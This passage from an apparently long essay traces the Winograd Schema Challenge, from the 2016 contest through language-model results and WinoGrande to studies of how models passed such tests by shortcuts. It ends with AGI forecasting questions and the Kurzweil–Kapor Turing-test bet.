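Other researchers doubted the claims from the start, and Kocijan and colleagues (2022) record their objections. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Davis in a letter that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow kind of sentence and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could solve it with the right resources. At a 2012 conference, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on the schemas would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent. Charles Ortiz and others suggested making systems explain their answers, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark an explanation.

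Good schemas were also hard to write. Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month and producing about three an hour. Many promising sentences failed. One was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish". It failed because people say "foolish mistake" far more often than "foolish book". The published collection eventually reached 150 schemas. The standard file contains 285 sentences, but many researchers use only the first 273, known as WSC273, to compare their results with older ones.

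A test of 273 sentences easily separates people, who score around 95%, from programs that guess, but it is much worse at ranking programs whose scores are only a few points apart. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the best of ten programs that guess at random will score above 55% more than a third of the time.

### The 2016 competition

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in July 2016 at an AI conference in New York. Nuance Communications, a speech-technology company, sponsored it and offered a $25,000 prize. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe the format in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. Because schemas are slow to write, the first round used 60 ordinary pronoun problems, most of them from published books. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". A program that scored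 90% would advance to a second round of real schemas. To win the prize, it had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within five points of human performance.

The organisers first tested their material on 21 people. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that 91% of the answers matched the intended ones, and the organisers kept the items on which people agreed most reliably.

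Four contestants entered six programs. Random guessing would have scored 44%, which is below half because some problems had more than two possible answers. The best score on the day was 48%, or 29 out of 60, and the lowest was 32%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected the three programs entered by Quan Liu, of the University of Science and Technology of China. When the organisers corrected the files, two of those programs scored 58%, or 35 out of 60. A program that guessed would get 29 or more right about three times in ten, and 35 or more about once in fifty. With six programs entered, these scores are weak evidence of skill. Nobody qualified for the second round, so the organisers didn't hold it. According to Kocijan and colleagues (2022), most of the other entrants had given their programs only the specific facts needed for the examples already published.

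Ortiz, one of the organisers, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that a convincing win would demonstrate "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge", of the kind people use every day. He didn't expect one at the next contest, planned for February 2018 in New Orleans.

That contest never took place. Nuance stopped sponsoring the competition and the organisers withdrew the prize. According to the Commonsense Reasoning website in 2019, groups at Microsoft, Facebook and the Allen Institute were still working on the problem. These groups measured their progress on the published sentences, which the organisers had meant for practice, whereas the contest would have used schemas that no entrant had seen.

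### Comparing probabilities

Many early programs worked roughly as Levesque had expected, by analysing the sentence, looking up relevant facts and reasoning from them. One such system, by Arpit Sharma, solved 84% of the 285 sentences when Sharma analysed them and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software did the analysis. The best rule-based program on all 273 sentences scored 57%.

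Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, did without the facts and the reasoning. They used language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Such a model can assign a probability to any sentence by multiplying together the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the version that the model rated as more probable. They got better results on the schemas when they scored only the words after the pronoun:

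Score(c) = P(w_(k+1), …, w_n | w_1, …, w_(k−1), c)

Here w_1 to w_n are the words of the sentence, w_k is the pronoun, and c is the candidate that replaces it. The table shows the calculation for "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", using invented probabilities.

| | "the suitcase" | "the trophy" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the noun after "because" | 0.020 | 0.004 |
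| Probability of "is too" after the noun | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Probability of "big" after "is too" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Score for the words after the noun | 0.0006 | 0.0024 |
| Score with the noun included | 0.000012 | 0.0000096 |

The score for the words after the noun is four times as high for the trophy, the correct answer. Including the noun in the score reverses the answer, because "trophy" is a rarer word than "suitcase". Trinh and Le found that this caused many errors. If the sentence ends in "small", the model needs to give that word a higher probability after "the suitcase is too" than after "the trophy is too". If those probabilities were 0.06 and 0.02, for instance, the scores would be 0.0018 and 0.0006, and the answer would switch to the suitcase.

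Trinh and Le combined ten models and scored 61.5%. They then collected about a million web documents that shared the most word sequences with the test questions, not counting the answers, and trained four more models on them. One of these scored 62.6% alone, and all fourteen together scored 63.7%, or 174 out of 273. They removed one document that contained some of the contest's pronoun problems.

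They concluded that their system had "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". As evidence, they compared the two versions of each sentence word by word to see where the probabilities differed most. In 115 of 178 correctly answered questions, the schema's changing word had one of the two largest differences. This shows that the system used the right word, but not necessarily in the right way, because a model that had learned only that racecars are fast would also show its largest difference at "fast".

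### Training on pronouns

Larger models did better with the same kind of comparison. In 2019 GPT-2 scored 70.7% without training on pronoun problems, according to OpenAI's *Better Language Models*. Other groups fine-tuned existing models, which means they trained them further on examples of a particular task.

Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. They blanked out the pronoun and adjusted the model to reduce this quantity:

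L = −log P(c₁) + α · max(0, log P(c₂) − log P(c₁) + β)

Here c₁ is the right noun and c₂ is the wrong one. The first term falls as the right noun becomes more probable. The second term adds a penalty, with weight α, unless the right noun is more probable than the wrong one by a margin β.

Their main training material was a set of 1,322 pronoun problems that undergraduates had written for an earlier study, minus six that also appeared in the 273 sentences. They made another 2.4 million examples automatically by finding Wikipedia sentences that use the same noun twice and blanking out the second use. BERT scored 61.9% both before this training and after training on the Wikipedia sentences alone. Training on the students' problems raised its score to 71.4%, and training on both sets raised it to 72.5%.

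After the Wikipedia training, Kocijan and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the model on half of the students' problems. It scored 70.3% when that half consisted of complete pairs and 66.3% when it consisted of one sentence from each pair. About 1,300 sentences can't contain much knowledge of the world. From them, the model more likely learned to apply knowledge from other text to this kind of question, or to use cues that such questions share. Later experiments tried to distinguish these two explanations.

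In June 2019 a group using RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, scored 89% on WNLI, a related set of questions built from Winograd schemas. A year earlier, BERT-based systems had done no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. In November, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on a new collection of more than 40,000 problems and reached 90.1% on the 273 sentences.

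| System | Year | Training on pronoun problems | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emami and colleagues' rules and web searches | 2018 | None | 57.1% |
| Trinh and Le's fourteen language models | 2018 | None | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | None | 70.7% |
| BERT | 2019 | Students' problems and 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Students' problems | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | WinoGrande | 90.1% |

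People scored 92.1% in a 2015 study that used 143 of the schemas and 96.5% in Sakaguchi and colleagues' own test. Kocijan and colleagues (2022) also list a 2018 result of 86.5%, which they call anomalously low and which came with no description of the method. The contest required a score of at least 90% and within five points of the human score. RoBERTa would have met that standard if people score 92.1%, but would have narrowly missed it if they score 96.5%. The contest would also have tested it on unseen schemas. Forecasters later used a 90% score as one of their conditions for general AI.

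Fine-tuning soon became less important. In 2020 GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, scored 88.3% without it.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the systems scoring 90% were getting the right answers for the wrong reasons, and they built WinoGrande partly to find out. People who write many test questions tend to repeat patterns without noticing, and a model can learn these patterns even when no single question looks faulty.

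Sakaguchi and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents for each pair of sentences. To vary the subjects, each worker had to include a word from a randomly chosen article on WikiHow, a site of how-to guides. The workers wrote about 77,000 questions. Three other workers then checked each question, and the team kept it only if most of them chose the intended answer, found it clearly more plausible than the other and could not get it from just the words near the pronoun. This left about 53,000 questions.

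The next stage was a filtering algorithm called AFLITE, which removes questions that a simple program can answer from patterns in the collection:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard them.
2. Run the other 47,000 or so through this model and record each question's embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents it.
3. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, to predict from the embedding whether the first or second answer is right. Have each classifier predict the answers to the questions outside its sample.
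4. For each question, calculate the share of these predictions that were correct. Among questions with a share of at least 75%, remove the 500 with the highest shares.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the remaining questions until a round removes fewer than 500 or fewer than 10,000 are left.

In one pair the filter caught, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive, and "ignored" and "dull" are both negative, so a program could pick the right answer by matching tone, without knowing anything about monkeys. A cruder filter based on single words hardly reduced such patterns.

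This left 12,282 questions, including 1,767 for the final test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test, and people scored 94.0% when the majority answer of three workers was used. When Sakaguchi and colleagues showed the model only the words around the blank, it scored 50%, so word associations near the blank were not enough to answer the questions.

Their training experiments are harder to interpret. RoBERTa reached 79.1% after training on all 40,938 training questions, most of which the filter had rejected. It scored 74.7% after training on about 10,000 questions drawn at random from that set, but did no better than chance after training on the 9,248 that had passed the filter. The model therefore learned something from the rejected questions that worked on the filtered test. It may have learned some real common sense, or patterns that the filter had failed to remove from the test.

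The filter also damaged Levesque's original design. It often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, but only complete pairs guarantee that a rule which ignores the changing word will score 50%. Sakaguchi and colleagues put the share of unpaired questions at about a third, while Kocijan and colleagues (2022) counted 56% and also found questions that broke the other rules. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", which gives away the answer. In another, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves.

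Scores on WinoGrande passed 84% and then 89% in 2020, and in 2021 UNICORN reached 91.3% after training on several commonsense benchmarks. General-purpose models did well with less preparation. GPT-3 scored 77.7%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 with a few examples in its prompt. As *WinoWhat* (2025) explains, the answers to the test questions are not public, so many researchers instead report results on a validation set of 1,267 questions.

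### How the designers explained the defeat

Vid Kocijan and colleagues (2022), who included designers of the schemas, wrote that they had wanted a challenge that was easy for people, simple to mark and an adequate test of common sense, and that they had achieved only the first two. Kocijan had been a graduate student when he worked on the 2019 system, much as Hovy had predicted.

The designers say their first mistake was assuming that a machine must do a task the way people do. People seem to resolve the trophy sentence by thinking about sizes and containers, so the designers took a correct answer as evidence of that knowledge. Models trained on enormous amounts of text showed that a machine could reach the correct answer another way. The designers had also assumed that common sense about pronouns would come with common sense about everything else, and that this would amount to general intelligence.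 They had given reasons for these assumptions, but no solid argument.

The test also covered too little of common sense, a flaw Messick would have called construct underrepresentation. Because good schemas were hard to find, the designers used whichever ones they could come up with instead of sampling common sense systematically. Only one schema involves reasoning about what people know of each other's beliefs. None involves an ethical question such as how to share scarce goods, and hardly any draw on crafts or farming.

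Even the trophy sentence tests only one use of what a person knows about containers. Someone who understands why the trophy won't fit also knows that it won't fit in a smaller suitcase, and can use this knowledge to pack a car or follow a film scene about packing. A model fine-tuned on pronouns might be unable to use the same fact for anything else. Kocijan and colleagues (2022) cite evidence of such gaps in the systems of the time. Models that answered a schema correctly often could not pick out the correct explanation, and GPT-3 failed on an example of story understanding from 1972.

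This supports their main point, that a system could pass the schemas without having reliable common sense. It doesn't quite support their further claim that resolving pronouns doesn't require common sense, since a system with patchy common sense may still have used it on the trophy sentence. The failures of systems built by 2022 also don't show anything about later ones. A later model might have much better common sense, but a high score on the schemas wouldn't show that it does.

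Kocijan and colleagues (2022) suggest that future tests use longer tasks, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new job from spoken or written instructions. They also suggest that an examiner could question a system interactively to see how far its understanding goes. Either kind of test would be harder to pass with a trick that works on one kind of sentence, but someone would have to judge the answers, which Levesque had been trying to avoid.

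## What the passing systems relied on: studies of shortcuts from 2018 onward

By 2019, language models were scoring 90% on the Winograd schemas. Researchers had already begun investigating how models scored so well on this and similar tests. They changed the conditions of the test, as Pfungst had done with Clever Hans. Some hid part of the question, some removed a cue that gave away the answer, and some wrote new questions in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. The clearest early examples come from tests of reasoning about sentences.

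### Hiding half of the question

In natural language inference, a system reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or must be false. To build SNLI, a large collection of such questions, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote as the false hypothesis that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

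Nobody should be able to answer these questions without seeing the caption. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program on the hypotheses alone. It used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, but it correctly answered 67.0% of the SNLI test questions. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a similar collection with more varied premises, the program scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common answer.

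The cues came from the workers' habits. To write something false, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described somebody as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was another sign of a false hypothesis, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. True hypotheses used general words such as "animal", and merely possible ones tended to be longer because the workers added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". The workers may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, where the sample answers described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" and had puppies running to catch a stick.

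This experiment shows that the questions contained a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences might not use it. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test into easy questions, which their program had answered correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. The cues clearly helped it, but 72.7% is still far better than guessing among three answers. The hard questions also contain cues. Removing every false hypothesis that contains "no", for example, would make the word a sign that a hypothesis is not false.

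Other tests had the same weakness. SWAG asks which of four endings best continues a description, and a language model wrote the wrong endings. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found that BERT picked the right ending 70.0% of the time without seeing the description and 80.9% of the time with it. Guessing would score 25%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that programs that see only the hypothesis also do well on inference questions written by language models. Programs trained on one model's questions did much better on other models' questions than on SNLI, so the model-written questions may share patterns that SNLI lacks.

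### Removing the cue

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a system reads a claim and a reason and chooses the background assumption that connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run out of twenty scored 77%, only three points below people with no training in the task, and its median run scored 71%.

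Niven and Kao then gave BERT the two assumptions without the claim or the reason, so that there was no argument left to understand. Its best run still scored 71%. The strongest single cue they found was the word "not". They measured a cue's coverage, the share of questions in which only one of the two assumptions contains it, and its productivity, the share of those questions in which that assumption is the right one. A system that follows the cue where it can and guesses elsewhere should score

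coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage) × 0.5

Over the whole collection, "not" had 64% coverage and 61% productivity, which gives a score of 57%. On the test questions alone, it had 77% coverage and 52% productivity, which gives only about 52%. The word therefore can't explain much of BERT's 71%. BERT must have combined many weaker cues, and Niven and Kao found that it depended on "not" less than simpler models did.

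To remove all such cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, which makes the other assumption the right one. Any pattern in the assumptions now points to the right answer once and the wrong answer once, so a system that uses only the assumptions scores 50%. BERT's best run on the new test scored 53%, and its average was 50%. Niven and Kao concluded that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion is fair for this trained model, but not for what BERT could have learned from better training data. It had only 1,210 training questions, and the cues appeared throughout them.

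### Making the cue mislead

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed which faulty rules a model would learn from MultiNLI and built a test, called HANS, around sentences on which those rules fail. Under one rule, a hypothesis is true if all its words appear in the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and only 261 contradict it. HANS contains 30,000 questions made from 30 templates. The rules give the right answer on the half where the hypothesis is true and the wrong answer on the other half.

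BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. Its scores on HANS were very different:

| Faulty rule | Example where it fails | BERT's score where the rule works | BERT's score where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis made of the premise's words is true | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken run of words from the premise is true | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 99% | 4% |
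| Any complete clause from the premise is true | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 98% | 16% |

A system that was guessing would have scored about 50% in the last column, because HANS has only two possible answers. BERT scored 4%, so it was consistently giving the wrong answer, as it would if it had learned the rule. A misleading cue is therefore more informative than a missing one, because when the cue is missing, a system that depends on it does no better than one that finds the questions too hard.

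McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure mostly to its training questions, because other experiments had shown that it could tell subjects from objects. They added 30,000 new examples in the style of HANS to its training, about 8% of the original amount, and its scores on HANS rose to nearly 100%. To check whether BERT had only learned the templates, they left some kinds of sentence out of the extra training and tested it on those. It did well on some of them, but scored 0% on passive sentences such as "The authors were supported by the tourists". On another research group's test of comparisons, the extra training raised BERT's score on the misleading questions from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but far less than the grammar behind them.

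### Why ordinary test scores miss shortcuts

Machine-learning researchers usually collect one large set of examples and set some aside at random for the final test. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on shortcuts, because the test examples contain the same cues. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on such test examples but fails on examples that differ from them systematically.

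"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) gives an example using pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A small neural network learned to sort them and did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Either one was enough to sort the training pictures correctly, so the network had no way to learn from them which one it was meant to use.

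Such shortcuts have appeared in practical systems too. One program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Geirhos and colleagues note that collecting more examples rarely removes such cues, because many reflect real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass.

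"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) recommends adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1903 for interpreting animal behaviour, so that nobody credits a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its success. Shortcuts adequately explain BERT's 77% on the argument task, since its score fell to chance without the cues. They don't adequately explain the best SNLI model's 86.5%, since a simple program using cues in the hypothesis scored only 67%.

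### Associations and swapped names in the Winograd schemas

Levesque's rules for the schemas excluded sentences that a program could answer by word association, but nobody had systematically checked whether the collection followed them. Trichelair and colleagues showed three people only the clause with the pronoun and the two nouns it could refer to. For "get it repaired", for instance, the nouns were "tree" and "roof". In 37 of the 273 sentences (13.5%), all three people strongly associated the clause with one noun and not at all with the other.

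Trinh and Le's fourteen language models, which had scored 63.7% overall in 2018, got 83.8% of these 37 sentences right and 60.6% of the rest. The associations helped them, but there were too few such sentences to raise the overall score much. A system that answered all 37 correctly and guessed the others would score only 57%.

A second experiment cast more doubt on the results. In 131 of the sentences, the two candidates can be swapped and the sentence still makes sense. In one of them, Emma didn't pass the ball to Janie "although she saw that she was open". Swapping the names changes the right answer for the first "she" from Emma to Janie. The fourteen models' score on these sentences fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the swap. Trichelair and colleagues also report that the models' answer changed along with the names, as it should have, in only 44% of cases.

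The models were right on 83 of the original sentences and 70 of the swapped ones. In the 73 cases where their answer stayed the same, they got exactly one version right. They therefore got both versions right in (83 + 70 − 73) / 2 = 40 cases, or 31%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A version of GPT-2 that scored 69% on the full test got both right in 61 cases, or 47%.

Changing the answer when the names change is necessary for common sense but not sufficient. An older program that searched the web for evidence ignored the names, so swapping them could not affect its accuracy, but it scored only 59% on these sentences.

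### Overlap with the training text

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include sentences much like those in the test. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched the training text of BERT and its successor RoBERTa for sentences with the same two main phrases as a test sentence, close together and in the same order. For "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", they found a sentence about somebody who stopped to pick something up "but he couldn't lift it because it was so heavy".

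BERT got 79.2% of the schemas right when the search found a match and 69.5% when it didn't. RoBERTa got 91.7% and 85.7%. RoBERTa's gap is very weak evidence of an effect, because only 21 schemas had no match in its training text, and one more right answer would have closed most of the gap. BERT's gap could also be chance. With 53 schemas that had a match and 220 that didn't, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if matches made no difference. But both models also did better on problems with matches in two other collections of pronoun problems, which makes a small real effect likely. As Emami and colleagues point out, sentences with matches may also simply be easier.

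Exact copies of the schemas didn't help. RoBERTa did slightly worse on the sentences with the closest matches than on the others, probably because a copy contains the same ambiguous pronoun and doesn't reveal the answer. This makes it harder to call the effect a shortcut. If a model learns from text about people failing to lift heavy boxes and applies this to a heavy son, it is using knowledge of the world, even if that knowledge came from a similar sentence.

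### Scoring the pairs together

Levesque built the schemas in pairs, but researchers scored each sentence separately. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a point only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right.

Let a be the share of sentences that a system gets right, and s the share of pairs in which it gets exactly one right. Each of those pairs contributes half of its sentences to a and nothing to the pair score, so

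pair score = a − s/2

A system that makes 20 errors on 100 pairs of sentences gets 90% of the sentences right. It has an error in 20 pairs if each error is in a different pair, but in only 10 if the errors always come two to a pair.

| System | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the word that changes | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses each sentence independently | 50% | 25% |
| 90% right, with every error in a different pair | 90% | 80% |
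| 90% right, with errors scattered at random | 90% | 81% |
| 90% right, with errors always two to a pair | 90% | 90% |

Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa after training it on WinoGrande. It got 244 of 272 schema sentences right (89.7%), and both sentences right in 108 of 136 pairs (79.4%). They took the lower figure as a sign that earlier scores had been inflated. But random errors alone would produce a drop of about that size, and people who get 95% of the sentences right would get about 90% of the pairs right. A system that ignored the word that differs between the two sentences would have scored 0% on pairs, so RoBERTa must have been using that word in most of them.

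On WinoGrande itself, RoBERTa got 71.5% of the paired sentences right, but it got both sentences right in only 58.5% of the pairs. Sakaguchi's filter had left many sentences without a partner, and RoBERTa's overall score of 78.3% implies that it got about 84% of those right. The unpaired sentences were easier, probably because they contained cues that a partner would have cancelled out.

Pair scoring can't detect a shortcut that uses the word that changes between the two sentences. In one schema, Sam has broken both ankles and is walking on crutches, and "they" will soon be "unnecessary". That word goes with crutches whatever the rest of the sentence contains. To look for such cues, Elazar and colleagues deleted the two nouns from each sentence, so that nobody could work out the answer. RoBERTa was given "doesn't fit into because it is too large", for example, and still had to choose between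 trophy and suitcase. It got 40% of the schema pairs right and 31% of the WinoGrande pairs, against 25% for guessing. Such cues clearly existed, but they can't account for a score of 79%. One of the pairs that RoBERTa got right without the nouns was the trophy and the suitcase, which is so famous that the model may have memorised the answers.

The researchers also tested models not trained on pronoun problems. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun, hid the word that differs between the paired sentences, and asked which of the two words belonged there. The best model got 58% of the schema pairs right but only 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that models without such training perform at random. The schema result doesn't fit that conclusion well, although they attributed it to cues. RoBERTa wasn't guessing on WinoGrande either. It got 55% of the sentences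 right but only 12.5% of the pairs, so it must have chosen the same word for both sentences in about 85% of the pairs. WinoGrande's unnatural English may have held the models back, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. One example describes somebody who buys a steel property and a wooden one, and asks which "property was harder".

### People take shortcuts too

A defender of the models can reply that people also rely on associations. People recognise objects faster in familiar surroundings, and some who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" say that Jerry played the violin. Knowing that crutches, unlike ankles, can become unnecessary is arguably part of common sense.

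The experiments suggest that people depend on such cues much less than the models of 2019 did. Geirhos and colleagues report that people recognise objects nearly as well when the usual surroundings are missing. On HANS, paid workers averaged only 76%, so the sentences were hard for people too, though three linguists averaged 97%. The workers scored 75% where the faulty rules work and 77% where they fail, and McCoy and colleagues found no sign that the rules caused their mistakes. BERT's scores in the two cases differed by about 80 points or more.

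### When the probe may be at fault

A model can also fail a probe because the probe is flawed, as *WinoWhat*, the 2025 study of WinoGrande by Gevers and colleagues at the University of Antwerp, illustrates. They rewrote the validation questions so that the blank came at the end. The trophy sentence might become "Something is too big for the trophy to fit in the suitcase, namely the ___". Language models drafted the new versions, and the researchers chose the best, corrected 433 of them and dropped 82 faulty questions.

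All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the new versions of the WinoGrande questions. The best, LLaMA 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 74% to 68%. Gevers and colleagues concluded that WinoGrande overstates how well language models reason. They found little sign that the models had memorised the questions. One family of models did worse on the new versions even though its training text contained none of the validation questions.

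The scoring changed along with the wording. For the original questions, the researchers used Trinh and Le's method of comparing the probabilities of the words after the noun. The reworded questions end with the blank, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves, which Trinh and Le had found to cause many errors. The Antwerp researchers believe the new scoring measures understanding more directly, and they suggest that it could explain the drop. If so, the drop is not evidence that the models fail when somebody rephrases a question. Using the same scoring for both versions would separate the two explanations.

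Their results on the original schemas are more suggestive. On a sample of 100, LLaMA 2 70B's score fell from 88% to 66%, while on 100 WinoGrande test questions whose answers had never been public, it fell from 79% to 70%. The change in scoring affected both samples, so the much larger fall on the schemas may reflect how often those sentences appear online.

### What later models get wrong

Most of the probes described so far tested only BERT, RoBERTa and models of their generation. The published probes also give a one-sided picture. Geirhos and colleagues recommend choosing tests on which most current models struggle, which is sensible for finding weaknesses, but tests that models pass get less attention as a result. A later model's success on an old probe may not mean much, because developers can easily train a model for a known probe, as the extra training that took BERT to nearly 100%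 on HANS shows.

A low score can also come from mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up parts of fifteen older benchmarks to make "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed badly written questions. This method misses any flawed question on which all the models agreed with the key.

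On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, flawed questions had caused about three-quarters of the models' apparent errors. The Winograd schemas were much more reliable. Vendrow and colleagues removed 5 of the 200 questions and found no wrong answers in the key. Flawed questions had caused only 10% of the apparent errors, and nearly all the rest were real mistakes by the models.

Of the 24 models tested, all available by January 2025, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this test, with 3 errors in 195 questions. Its score of 98.5% was higher than the 92% to 96.5% that people scored in earlier studies. OpenAI's o1 made 5 errors at its highest setting, and the weakest model, Mistral Small, made 39. None of the crude shortcuts found in the earlier studies could produce Claude's score, but a model's training data might have included online discussions of the schemas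 along with their answers.

In one question, somebody couldn't find a spoon and stirred their coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what got full of ink, most of the models chose the pen instead of the coffee. Pens are usually full of ink, so the association leads to the wrong answer, as the cues in HANS do. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, which OpenAI designed for step-by-step reasoning, were among the models that made this mistake.

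## Milestones written into forecasting questions, 2002 to 2022

While researchers were finding out how language models passed such tests, forecasters were using the same tests to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). They needed a definition because people who bet on an event have to agree afterwards on whether it happened. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody could settle a bet on whether they were right.

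Forecasters usually avoid this problem by writing fixed-threshold questions, which they settle by checking whether a system has reached a score or passed a test named in advance. A question's resolution criteria are the written conditions for how and when to settle it.

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. One of its questions, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, had no fixed threshold. The creator promised to settle it by whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, so bettors had to forecast the experts' opinions. One user objected that this was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. The creator expected weak AGI to arrive in time but bet against it anyway, because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

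A fixed threshold avoids this, but the forecast is then about the threshold and no longer about the idea in the question's title. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs two more probabilities:

P(G) = P(T) × P(G | T) + P(not T) × P(G | not T)

Here T means that some system meets the threshold by a given date, and G means that general AI, as the forecaster understands it, exists by then. Suppose a forecaster gives T a 60% chance, which is the only number a forecasting website collects. If the forecaster also thinks G is 70% likely if T happens and 10% likely if it doesn't, the chance of G is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.1), or 46%.

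### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

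Kurzweil argued that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence could get a machine through a properly designed Turing test. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) thought a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. Conversation seemed much harder to him. He argued that most of what people know about having a body and emotions is tacit, so a machine could not learn it from books, and "a smart judge bent on exposing it" would find the gap.

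The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are much stricter than those of any Loebner contest. A committee with one member for each man and a third in the middle chooses three judges and three human competitors, whom the judges must not know. Each judge exchanges typed messages with the computer and each of the three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

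- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking guards against lenient judges. A judge who calls everybody human would help the computer meet the voting condition, but would still have to rank it above or below each human competitor. The rules also exclude human competitors with brain implants, so that none of them is partly machine.

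The rules leave some important decisions to the committee. They call for at least three trials in a session but don't state how many the computer has to pass. Suppose each judge independently has a 30% chance of taking it for a human, the figure in Turing's forecast. The chance that at least two of three do so is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

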